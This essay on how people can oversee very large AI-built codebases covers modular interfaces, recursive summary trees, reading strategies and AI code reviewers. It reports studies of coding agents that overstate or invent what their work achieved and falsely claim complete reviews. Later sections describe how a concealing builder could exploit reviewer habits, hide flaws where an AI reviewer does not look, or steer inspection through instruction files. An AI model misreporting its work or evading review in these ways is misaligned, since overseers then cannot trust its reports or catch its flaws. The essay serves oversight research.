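When an AI system builds the software, the overseer can demand a design that is easy to check. The overseer might limit the size of modules, require each one to list its assumptions and guarantees, and forbid access to another module's private internals. Automatic tools can enforce many of these rules and reject code that breaks them before anyone reviews it. Human teams often abandon such rules when deadlines approach because following them is tedious, but an AI builder can rewrite a module to comply in minutes.

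Dependable interfaces could greatly reduce the rechecking needed after a change. Suppose an artefact has 2,000 modules, and a change affects one on which ten others rely. A person can recheck those 11 in about 14 hours, but unless the interfaces are dependable, the overseer has no good reason to think that the other 1,989 are unaffected.

Checking the interfaces takes time, however. Comparing 20,000 assumptions with the corresponding guarantees, at two minutes each, takes about 670 hours, which adds roughly a quarter to the time needed to read every module. Strict boundaries can also make software slower, because modules have to pass data through approved routes instead of sharing it directly. The rules may also make the builder worse at its job. Winninger cites work by Dente and colleagues in which architectural rules substantially raised coding agents' failure rates. Winninger suspects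 that rules enforced by tools do less damage than written instructions, because the agent does not have to remember them, but did not measure how well agents write code under the constraints.

A list of assumptions may also be incomplete, either by accident or because the builder is hiding something. One way to find gaps is to replace a module's neighbours with substitutes that satisfy the stated interface but are otherwise as difficult for the module as possible. If process A's interface requires only that process B preserve the greatest common divisor, a test could run A with many different processes that do so. Some would change *b* at the wrong moment, and A's wrong answers would reveal the missing assumption. An AI system can write such substitutes with little effort, but they will expose only the assumptions they violate.

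Some software would become too slow if it were divided cleanly. A trading system or a video encoder may be fast because its parts share memory and depend on each other's timing. A builder can still keep the interdependent code small and separate it from the rest, so that the overseer knows which code they must read together.

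## Summarising the parts for someone who will not read them

If reviewers check 2,000 modules separately, they produce 2,000 sets of findings, and the person responsible for the whole system is unlikely to read them all. To give that person something shorter, a model can build a *summary tree* by summarising the parts, then repeatedly summarising the summaries until a single account of the whole remains.

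### How a summary tree works

The procedure is simple:

1. Split the artefact into pieces short enough to read in one go.
2. Summarise each piece.
3. Put the summaries into groups of ten and write one summary of each group.
4. Repeat step 3 until only one summary is left.
5. Link every summary to the ones below it, and the lowest ones to the source, so that a reader can go back down.

For the million-line codebase, the model writes 2,000 module summaries, then 200 that each cover ten modules, then 20, then 2, then 1. At 200 words each, the summaries total about 445,000 words, but the overseer starts with only the final one. To follow up on something in it, they read the two summaries below it, choose one, read the ten below that, and continue down to a single module. They read 33 summaries in all, which takes about half an hour, before opening any code.

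### OpenAI's experiment with books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran the founding test of this method for scalable oversight in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They used novels and other books because they wanted to train a model on a task whose results people cannot judge quickly. The people they paid to write and rate summaries took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. They needed less than a fiftieth of that time to summarise or judge one small section.

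A fixed rule divided each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and usually needed two more rounds to reach a single summary. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some context from the story so far.

Training started at the bottom of the tree. Labellers wrote summaries of passages, and a version of GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The labellers then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and reinforcement learning trained it to write the kind they preferred. Training moved up a level only when the passage summaries looked reasonable. For whole books, training on just the first group of passages and the summary above them worked about as well as training on the full tree.

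The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human-written summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human-written ones.

The labellers complained that the model confused characters and listed events without conveying what the book was about. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand in a dance, and the model, which had only that passage as input, reported a marriage proposal.

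Mistakes like this became input for the next level. Labellers were unlikely to catch them there, because they compared each summary with the lower-level summaries it was based on, not with the book. An accurate summary of inaccurate summaries could therefore get a high score. Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than any individual step, as we would expect if errors accumulate. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers and models to consult the original text at every level, but their models could take in only 2,048 tokens.

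The model also filled gaps from memory. When the researchers gave it a Harry Potter book with many characters renamed, it still called the villain Voldemort. A model that summarises code can make the same kind of mistake by describing what such code usually does rather than what this code does.

### Documentation for whole codebases

Tools now build summary trees for entire codebases. Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025) describe one in *CodeWiki*. It maps the dependencies between parts of the code and uses the map to divide the code into modules. An agent documents each module, handing parts of it to other agents if it is too complex, and a model merges the results level by level. They tested the tool on seven projects of 86,000 to 1.4 million lines. It scored 68.8% on average, against 64.1% for DeepWiki, a commercial service, although DeepWiki did better on the largest project.

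These scores are weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers had models turn each project's official documentation into a list of requirements, and other models judged whether the generated documentation covered each one. Nobody compared the generated documentation with the code, so it could mention every feature, describe several wrongly, and still score well. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier tools, that they define good documentation only implicitly, through their prompts and output formats.

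A more demanding test is whether someone can use the documentation to answer questions about the code. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, built such questions from 4,170 pull requests in 12 Python projects. A model received excerpts from the documentation and a description of a feature. It had to decide whether the project had that feature, name the files that implement it, and fill in missing details.

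RepoAgent, a tool that describes each function and class separately, produced the best documentation. With it, models judged whether a feature existed with 62% to 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They filled in 26% to 30% of the details exactly, compared with 17% to 20% without documentation. Documentation of whole files did worse, and DeepWiki's summaries of whole modules usually did worst.

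This ranking is what we would expect if each round of summarising loses information, but the tools differ in other ways too. The models answering the questions date from 2025 and were given at most 4,096 tokens of documentation at a time, so some failures may come from the search that selected the excerpts.

Wang and colleagues also show why a model's opinion of documentation is a poor substitute for such a test. In one example, an AI judge gave full marks to two sets of documentation, but a model could fill in all four missing details with one set and none with the other.

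Imperfect documentation can still be useful. A coding agent resolved 30 of 57 reported issues with RepoAgent's documentation and 25 without it. But the agent could test its repairs, as a maintainer fixing a bug can.

### How facts disappear on the way up

In the tree for the million-line codebase, a fact about one module reaches the top only if all five rounds of summarising keep it. If each round keeps 90% of the facts it receives, 59% (0.9^5) reach the top.

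This average is misleading because summaries are much more likely to keep some facts than others. Every summary of a billing system will mention that it charges customers. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that when a model condenses a text, it loses exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules first. Software flaws are often in these details. Billing reads prices in cents and Catalogue sends them in dollars, but each fact looks trivial to someone summarising only that part, because the two facts matter only together.

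To notice the mismatch, a model has to see both facts at once. Each fact must be kept through one round of summarising if the two modules are in the same group of ten, and through four if they are in opposite halves of the tree. The table assumes that losses are independent.

| Chance of surviving each round | One fact reaches the top | Both facts meet, same group of ten | Both facts meet, opposite halves |
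|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 95% | 98% | 92% |
| 90% | 59% | 81% | 43% |
| 50% | 3% | 25% | 0.4% |

A tree of summaries that keeps 99% of the prominent facts and 50% of the details would read very well, but would almost never reveal a mismatch between distant modules.

It helps to summarise related code together. Many tools group code by the project's folders, which may have little to do with what the code does. *RepoSummary* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical records system in which one folder held about a third of all the files, so a summary of that folder became little more than a list of everything the system does. The paper's tool instead groups functions that call each other or have similar descriptions. In three Java projects, it fully covered 71.1% of the features in the human-written documentation, compared with 61.2% for the best earlier tool. However, no grouping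 can put every related pair of modules together.

Some details disappear before any merging. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, had a model explain a program, made a small change to what the program does, and asked for a new explanation. They then checked whether a person could identify the change by comparing the two explanations. One program included a function called `get_min`, which returns the first item of a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest item first. After the researchers changed the function to return the last item, GPT-4 still wrote that it "returns the smallest element in the heap", which is what the function was meant to do.

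On 150 altered versions of short human-written programs, GPT-4's explanations revealed the change in 49.3% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 85.3%. Current models are probably better still. But GPT-5.2's explanations missed about one change in seven, even though each covered a single short program and did not have to fit a whole module into 200 words. GPT-4's rate also fell as programs became more complex, from 76.5% on single functions to 17.3% on programs that run several tasks at once.

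Better models cannot remove the problem entirely. *KVMem* (2026) points out that any method of condensing text must sometimes turn two different originals into the same summary. If a codebase with a flaw and one without it have the same summary, nobody can tell from the summary which one it describes. The only way to be sure of keeping the relevant detail is to know in advance what the reader will ask.

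### Writing from the source instead of from summaries

Much of the loss seems to come from summarising summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one condition, a model played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight players each played one round in turn and left the next player a note of up to 300 characters. The games' designer could fit all the rules into a note of that length, and a model that read such a note nearly always won.

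All six models learned less in the chain of players than alone. Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of every earlier round, instead of just the previous note and the latest round. In the games where the chain had lost most, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the two stronger of the three models compared, even though the notes were no longer than before. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes included 47% of the rules, up from 24%. Telling writers to record their evidence, or to keep a structured list of what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

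Liu's explanation is that some rules become apparent only over several rounds, so nobody who sees just one round can write them down. Likewise, nobody who sees just one module can report a mismatch between modules. However, the players formed a chain, so the percentages may not apply to a tree.

For the codebase, this suggests writing higher summaries directly from the code whenever the code fits in the model's context window. A million-token window can hold ten modules (about 50,000 tokens) or a hundred (about 500,000). Only the top three summaries would need to be written from other summaries. A fact would pass through three rounds of summarising instead of five, which raises its chance of reaching the top from 59% to 73% if each round still keeps 90% of facts. The cost of model input would rise from about $100 to $300. Assuming 90% is generous when a model condenses 50,000 lines at once,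 because its effective context may be much shorter than its window.

An option that takes less compute is to supply only selected passages of the source at each merge. Because repeated merging can amplify a model's false statements, Ou and Lapata tested several versions of this on legal documents and stories in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025). All the versions consistently did better than ordinary merging. The tests used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old.

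### Other repairs

If the overseer knows what they want to find out, the model can write every summary to help answer that question. Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 questions about books and film scripts. They could answer 29 correctly from summary trees built for the question and 10 from general-purpose trees. The sample was small and the researchers marked the answers themselves, but the difference is large.

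For the codebase, the question might be which unit each module uses for every amount of money it sends or receives. The answers are short enough to keep in a table, so a program can compare them across every connection between modules and nothing has to be merged. One question costs about $100 in model input, and twenty cost about $2,000. The main limitation is that the method finds only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to ask about.

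Links from each statement to the lines that support it let a reader check the statement in a minute or two. They help readers catch false statements but not omissions, because a missing fact has no link. The links may also be incomplete. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, links from features to source files included only 53.0% of the files they should have, although this was much better than the earlier tool's 29.9%.

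Comparing two independent summaries can reveal omissions. If each has a 59% chance of including a fact and their omissions are independent, at least one will include it 83% of the time. But the omissions are probably correlated, since both models may rate the same detail as unimportant. Dividing the code differently for each summary, for example by folder in one and by flow in the other, should help more than running the same process twice. Wu and colleagues found that just moving the boundaries between passages changed their model's summaries significantly.

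The most informative way to check a summary is to answer the same questions twice, first from the summary and then from the code. The proportion of answers that differ shows how far to trust the summary on questions of that kind. The questions should be drawn from the code, because questions drawn from the summary can only test what it already mentions. They should also cover details such as units, limits and error handling, since a summary that is reliable about a system's purpose may be unreliable about these.

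An overseer could also apply Khatib and colleagues' method to a whole tree. They would change Catalogue to send prices in a different unit, rebuild the five summaries between that module and the top, and see how far up the change is still visible. They would also need to rebuild the same summaries without changing the code, because a model's wording varies from run to run. Repeating this with a few dozen changes would replace the assumed 90% with a measured figure for each level.

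### When the builder describes its own work

All of this assumes that whoever writes the summaries is trying to describe the code accurately, but the overseer's first summary often comes from the agent that built the software.

Estimates of how often such descriptions are wrong vary widely with the method. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They used an automatic score based on simple signs, such as whether a pull request that mentions tests in its description changes any test files. In a hand-checked sample, the score detected just 55% of the clear mismatches. It also could not detect plausible but false statements about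 what the code does.

Gong and colleagues classified by hand 432 partial or serious mismatches between agents' descriptions of their changes and the changes themselves. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. A reviewer can catch an invented change by looking for it, but has no reason to look for one the description leaves out.

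*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports reassuring results. On one measure of how closely descriptions match code changes in meaning, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93. But such measures mostly reflect whether two texts are about the same thing, so descriptions of a fix that works and one that fails would score almost the same.

Closer reading finds problems much more often. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports. Besides the code changes, these reports cover things like which tests the agent ran and what it concluded from them, so the agent had more to get wrong.

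Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. For example, one agent was asked to fix server errors about missing database tables. It added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything needed them. But each instruction to create a table began with a comment, which led the code to discard the instruction, so it created no tables.

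Researchers built a tool that checks each claim in a report against the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the false claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the tool's underlying model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. A team can use such a tool only if it keeps the full record of the agent's work.

An agent asked to summarise a codebase may also misreport how much of the code it has read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review file collections small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed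 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

The researchers made these tasks laborious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use. An easy precaution for a summary tree is to have a fixed program pass the text of each module to the model, so that the agent cannot choose to skip any.

A builder's summary is best treated as testimony, whose value as evidence depends on what the builder knows and what it gains from being believed. Courts give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest, and such statements also seem more reliable when they come from coding agents. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, all nine reports with unsupported claims said that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial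 completion or failure. An overseer can usually act on an admission at once, but should ask for evidence when a builder reports success.

The builder's names and comments can also mislead anyone else who summarises the code, as `get_min` may have misled GPT-4. An overseer can have a different model summarise the code with the comments removed and the names replaced by neutral ones, without showing it the builder's account. These changes make the code harder to understand, so some differences between its summary and the builder's will come from the second model's mistakes. Somebody has to read the source to find out which is right.

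## Deciding where to read closely

Reading source code closely is slow, so an overseer has to ration it. Suppose the overseer of the million-line codebase can pay for 125 hours of close reading. At 400 lines an hour, that covers 50,000 lines, or 100 of the 2,000 modules. The other 1,900 get only automatic checks, summaries and whatever AI reviewers provide, so it matters a lot which 100 the overseer picks.

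Levy and Feitelson cite an encouraging case. In *Comprehending source code of large software system for reuse*, Kulkarni (2016) tried to understand a system of 500,000 lines. Working both down from the system's purpose and up from its code, Kulkarni eventually found about 25,000 lines that were critical to understanding the whole. That is 5% of the system, the same share as 100 modules out of 2,000.

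This is only one system, though, and finding the right 5% took work. Kulkarni wanted to reuse the software, so the critical lines were those that explained how it worked. But a dangerous flaw can be in code that does not help explain the system, such as a forgotten maintenance script.

### How programmers choose what to read

*Information foraging theory* compares people looking for information to predators looking for prey. *How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (Lawrance, Bogart et al., 2013) applies it to programmers. The prey is whatever the programmer needs to know, and it may be in any of many patches, such as functions or documents. Programmers use *cues*, such as names and comments, to guess what lies further on. The *scent* of a cue is how likely the programmer thinks it is to lead to the prey.

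According to the theory, the programmer follows the path with the highest ratio of expected value to expected cost, which Henley writes as E(*v*)/E(*c*). An overseer can use the same rule deliberately. Suppose a 500-line payments module has an 8% chance of containing a serious flaw and takes 1.25 hours to read, which is 6.4% per hour. A 100-line settings file has a 3% chance and takes 15 minutes, which is 12% per hour. If the flaws would be equally harmful, the overseer should read the settings file first.

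Lawrance and colleagues tested the theory on ten professionals who were debugging a real open-source program. The programmers talked about scent far more often than about hypotheses about the program. The researchers also built a computer model that scored each link in the code by how closely the words near it matched the bug report. The model was better at predicting where the programmers would go than comparable models that ignored scent. *Using information scent to model the dynamic foraging behavior of programmers*, a related study by Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues, found that the model came close to the programmers' combined choices. Reading paths are therefore fairly predictable, which is a problem if the builder has something to hide.

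Lawrance and colleagues cite an estimate that programmers spend 35% of their time navigating, and the nine professionals in *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets* spent 50% of theirs foraging for information. *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally* (Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues, 2016) found that over half of developers' navigation choices yielded less than they had predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort than they had predicted. An overseer's first ranking of modules will probably be wrong in the same ways, so it makes sense to revise it while reading.

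People's purpose in reading affects where they look. In *To fix or to learn?*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2015) asked about half of 11 participants to fix a bug and the rest to learn enough to help someone else fix it. The two groups got information from different kinds of places and succeeded with different tactics. None of the participants was reviewing code, but a reviewer told to approve a module may well read different lines from one told to find a way to steal customer data through it.

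### Four routes through the code

One way to choose what to read is to follow a flow. The reader picks a job, such as closing a customer's account, and finds its entry point, which might be a button or a scheduled task. They read the code that runs first, note which modules it calls and what data it passes to them, and then do the same for those modules. They stop when the job has had its effect, such as a change in the database. At each step they check that one module sends the data the next one needs. Levy and Feitelson point out that a reader can trace a flow at several levels, first between large subsystems and then between the functions inside them. Subsystems usually communicate by sending messages instead of calling each other's functions, so a tool that lists function calls can miss the connections between them.

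Another route runs in the opposite direction. A *backward slice* is everything in a program that can influence a chosen line. The reader starts with a dangerous action and asks which values it uses and which conditions decide whether it runs. They then find every line that affects those values and conditions, and repeat the process until nothing new turns up. Here is part of a job that erases old invoices:

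```
1  years = settings.read("keep_invoices_for")
2  cutoff = today - years
3  log("Clean-up started")
4  for invoice in invoices:
5      if invoice.date < cutoff:
6          erase(invoice)
```

Line 6 performs the erasure, which is the dangerous action. Line 5 determines whether it runs, line 4 supplies the invoice, line 2 sets the cutoff and line 1 supplies the number of years. Line 3 does not affect the erasure, so the reader can skip it. The slice also includes every place outside this file that can change the setting `keep_invoices_for`.

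Slices are useful for gathering delocalised plans. In the personnel database, a backward slice from the line that saves the file includes every line that changes NCHNGE, wherever that line appears. Programs can compute slices automatically, but the results are often large. If a tool cannot determine which of ten functions a line will call, it has to include all ten.

Readers can also start with the most connected modules, since a fault in a module that 300 others rely on can do damage in many places. The simplest method is to count how many modules depend on each one. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), the coding agent Aider instead applies PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which scores a page more highly if important pages link to it. This approach works badly for code with few connections, such as a script that somebody runs once a year to delete old accounts.

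The last route starts with recent or unusual changes. If the overseer has already approved an earlier version, they can compare the new version with it and begin with the largest changes, or with files that have often needed bug fixes. Even without an earlier version, some modules may look out of place, such as a report generator that opens a network connection. If the team kept the history of the AI system's work, the overseer can also check for modules that the system repeatedly changed together although neither mentions the other, since they may share an unstated assumption.

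### One question by two routes

Suppose the law requires the company to keep invoices for seven years, and the overseer wants to know whether the million-line system can ever erase one sooner.

One reader spends 15 hours following the nightly clean-up through 12 modules, from the scheduler that starts it to the database. The reader finds nothing wrong. The setting is seven years, the calculation is right, and only invoices older than that reach the line that erases them.

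A second reader searches for every command that can erase an invoice and finds four. One is in the clean-up, and the others are in a tool that merges duplicate accounts, a handler for privacy requests and a script that resets test data. Slicing backwards from all four leads to about 100 relevant lines in each of 40 modules, which take 10 hours to read. The reader finds that the merging tool erases the duplicate account's invoices without checking their age.

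| | Following the clean-up | Slicing back from every erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 12 whole modules | 4,000 lines in 40 modules |
| Time | 15 hours | 10 hours |
| Finds | Whether the clean-up runs and keeps to seven years | The merging tool's mistake |
| Misses | Every other way to erase an invoice | Erasures that no command in the code mentions |

The slice has a serious gap because it can miss records that the database deletes automatically. In many databases, deleting a customer can also delete that customer's invoices, even though no line of the program erases an invoice. A reader who followed the account-closing flow and then checked what remained in the database might notice this. The slice also cannot show whether the scheduler ever starts the clean-up. Neither the slice nor the account-closing check would reveal invoices that the system never saved.

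Slicing suits questions about whether something can ever happen, and following a flow suits questions about whether a job works. When a mistake would be very serious, it may be worth doing both.

### The order of reading

The order in which reviewers read files may also matter. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to follow that order. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of moves between files were to the next one in the list.

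In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests in 138 Java projects. Files listed near the top of a pull request received more comments, even after the researchers accounted for factors such as the number of lines changed. They then asked 106 participants to review a change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and an unrelated one in the last. About half the participants saw those two files in swapped positions.

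| Defect | Found when first | Found when last | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forgotten boundary case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing `break` statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

Placing the file last reduced participants' odds of finding the boundary-case defect by 64%. The effect on the other defect was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet most said afterwards that position had not affected their results. The change was only about 250 lines, so attention seems to fade well within the limits that reviewing guides recommend.

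The effect on finished software seems to be much smaller. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied 330,343 pull requests and checked which files later turned up in bug fixes. The share rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. Alphabetical order tends to put particular kinds of file near the end, which may explain some of this difference. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, which should trouble anyone who treats comments as proof of careful review.

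Showing code changes in a better order might help reviewers connect related pieces of code. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested this in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* with 50 participants, 46 of them professional developers. Each reviewed one small change and two larger ones, with the related parts either close together or scattered. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the better orders and 7.0 with the worse ones, but individual results varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants.

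Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the larger ones. The changes contained different defects, which could explain the gap, so the researchers also compared how often reviewers caught one type, two arguments in the wrong order. Reviewers caught it 76% of the time in the small change but only 36% of the time in a large one.

Baum and colleagues also measured working memory by asking participants to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores tended to find more delocalised defects, which a reader can spot only by considering several parts of the code together. The correlation was weak (0.24), and there was none for other defects. This suggests giving reviewers less to remember when they look for faults between modules, for example by showing the related code side by side.

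Position effects are easy to counteract. If several people review the same modules, the overseer can give each of them a different order, so that no module is always last.

### How models find their way

Most coding agents also follow cues. Of the 13 that *Inside the Scaffold* examined, eight find code by searching for words or patterns. Others use maps of the code's structure, such as a *call graph*, a record of which functions call which others.

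Plain text search works surprisingly well for finding faulty code. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on 274 reported bugs. An agent succeeded if its top five guesses included every function that needed changing. Codex, which searches text, succeeded on 83.2% of the bugs, and LocAgent, which uses a graph, on 59.5%. When text search failed, it often led the agent to code that called the faulty function but not to the function itself.

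Lin and colleagues then added code comments that listed, for example, which functions use the function below the comment. This raised the success rate by only 2.2 percentage points, but it roughly halved the variation between runs. That could be valuable for oversight, because an agent that takes a different path each time may find a flaw in one run and miss it in another.

Search does worse when the relevant file shares no words with the task. Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, gave Claude Code 30 tasks in a blogging application of about 3,500 lines. One task, adding a logger to a class named BaseRepository, also required changing `database.py`, which creates objects of that kind but contains none of the task's keywords. On ten tasks like this, the agent opened 76.2% of the files it needed. With a tool that listed each file's dependencies, it opened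 99.4%.

However, agents never called the tool in 58% of the trials where it was available, although their instructions told them to. Paipuru had also improved the instructions for the hidden-file tasks, which may account for some of the gain. An overseer who wants an agent to consider dependencies should probably put them directly into its input, as Lin and colleagues did, instead of relying on it to call a tool.

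### Querying a long input in pieces

Following cues always leaves some text unread. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a way for a model to work through an input far larger than its context window:

1. A program stores the whole input outside the model and tells the model only how long it is, how it begins and how to access it.
2. The model writes code that searches the input, cuts it into pieces or passes pieces to other calls of a language model with a question about each.
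3. The program runs the code, stores the results, and returns only a short extract of whatever the code printed.
4. The model writes more code in response, and continues until it has an answer.

Importantly, the model can write a short loop to ask the same question about all 2,000 modules and compare the answers, as in the earlier check on units of money. It doesn't have to decide which modules look relevant.

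The table gives results for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the questions about individual pieces. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent, which here had the input in a searchable file.

| Task | Input (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | Recursive | OpenCode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions about a codebase | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Facts spread over 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 91.3 | 94.0 |
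| Counts that need nearly every entry | 131,000 | 44.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Comparisons of nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 4.8 |

GPT-5 alone did badly on the first two tasks partly because many inputs did not fit in its context window. An agent that could search a file did as well as the recursive method on both. The big difference is in the last row, where the answer depends on comparing pairs. Finding one module that uses cents and another that uses dollars is that kind of task. When Zhang and colleagues let the calls make further calls, up to three levels deep, the score rose to 76.0.

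Later tests cast doubt on how much the recursion contributes. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 correctly answered 65.2% of the codebase questions when it could write code but not call other models, and 59.5% when it could do both. With only 50 questions, that is a difference of about three, and Zhang and colleagues had found a small difference in the other direction. Having the model make eight attempts and selecting one based on agreement, confidence and brevity helped more than recursion did. The paper also found that recursion often made results worse when the input already fitted in the window. It did not repeat the test on pairs, where the original gain was largest.

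Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried the method on two other models, with 20 questions per test. Allowing a second level of calls usually lowered accuracy, and on a simple search it raised DeepSeek v3.2's average time from 89 seconds to 345. Without the method, the same search took under four seconds and was always right. In one run, Wang asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, and the model answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

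Whatever the method's scores, the code that the model writes gives an overseer a short record of how it searched. It shows whether the model looped over all 2,000 modules or just searched for "price" and examined the 60 that came up. Zhang and colleagues observed that models often narrow the search this way, based on guesses about where the answer will be.

### Where cues lead readers astray

The builder of an artefact writes most of the cues that guide a reader through it, including the names and comments. If a routine that exports customer records is in a module named `date_format`, a reader worried about privacy has almost no reason to open that module. The instruction files that many projects now include for coding agents can also mislead an AI reviewer. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents given these files explore more of the codebase and use the tools named in them more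 often. An AI reviewer that follows the builder's instruction file lets the builder guide the inspection, so the overseer should remove or replace the file.

Even when the builder is honest, cues tend to lead readers to whatever is easy to find. A reader who searches for "permission" will see every module that checks permissions, and may be reassured. But the search won't return a dangerous module that lacks a necessary check, because that module doesn't contain the word.

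Readers can find some missing checks by searching for the actions that require them. Suppose 120 modules read customer data and 117 of them call the permission check. That leaves three modules to read closely. This works only if somebody remembers that the check is required.

A builder with something to hide can exploit all of these habits. It can expect reviewers to start at the top of the list, read the largest changes and the modules with alarming names, and spend less time on tests. Bacchelli reports that tests are only about half as likely as other code to come up in discussion. If the reviewer is an AI model that the builder can also run, the builder can watch where it looks and put the flaw somewhere else.

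### Mixing risk and chance

The overseer can partly remedy this by choosing some modules by risk and the rest at random. Of the 100 modules the overseer can read closely, 70 might be chosen because they handle money, customer data or access rights, or because many others depend on them. The overseer draws the other 30 at random from the remaining 1,930, but only after the builder has finished.

A sample this small will probably miss a single well-hidden flaw, but it is more likely to catch widespread carelessness. If the builder cut corners in 100 of the 1,930 modules, the sample of 30 has about an 80% chance of including at least one of them. The overseer can also read every module where a flaw would be catastrophic, and give moderately risky ones a higher chance of being sampled than the rest.

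Chance can also decide which flows to follow, which dangerous actions to slice back from and in what order to read the files.

The random modules also test the overseer's judgement. If readers find serious flaws in 14 of the 70 modules chosen by risk and in 6 of the 30 random ones, the rate is 20% in both groups and the risk ranking has not helped. The overseer should then look at what the six flawed random modules have in common and use it to choose what to read next.

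## Using AI reviewers to read the rest

If people read 100 of the 2,000 modules in the million-line codebase, AI reviewers can read the other 1,900. They cost little and don't get tired, but they miss flaws, and several of them may miss the same ones.

### When finding a flaw is cheaper than building

A builder has to search among many possible programs for a correct one, while a reviewer has only one program to consider and can reject it after finding a single input that makes it fail. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this difference to how long search can take. Anyone who can check an answer could also find one by testing candidates until one passes, but this may take impossibly long. No one knows whether a shortcut always exists, which is the P versus NP question in computer science.

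Suppose an AI system writes a function that splits a bill equally. A reviewer might try splitting $100 among three people, get three shares of $33.33 and notice that a cent is missing. Finding this bug takes one guess and one sum, but approving the function means ruling out every such failure, which no single input can do. The reviewer therefore has a much larger advantage in showing that code is wrong than in showing that it is right.

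The advantage also shrinks when the flaw is hard to search for, such as a mismatch of units between two distant modules.

Checking is also hard when nobody has stated exactly what the code should do. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that checking code used to be easier than writing it, but that for coding agents, reliable checking has become harder. Automatic tests only approximate what the user wants, and the checks that come closer depend more on judgement.

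### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained its Codex coding model to review code as well as write it, and Trębacz and her colleagues described the results in December 2025. The reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Its precursor was CriticGPT, a 2024 model that wrote critiques to help people find bugs in AI-written code. Trębacz says CriticGPT shaped the later work but was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use.

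Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the change, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. This is fast, but the reviewer cannot see what else depends on the changed code. In OpenAI's tests on recent open-source code, GPT-5 made many valuable comments when limited to this view, but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review helped further. Experienced engineers judged the comments, though Trębacz says even they struggled to tell whether a comment was right when they did not maintain the code.

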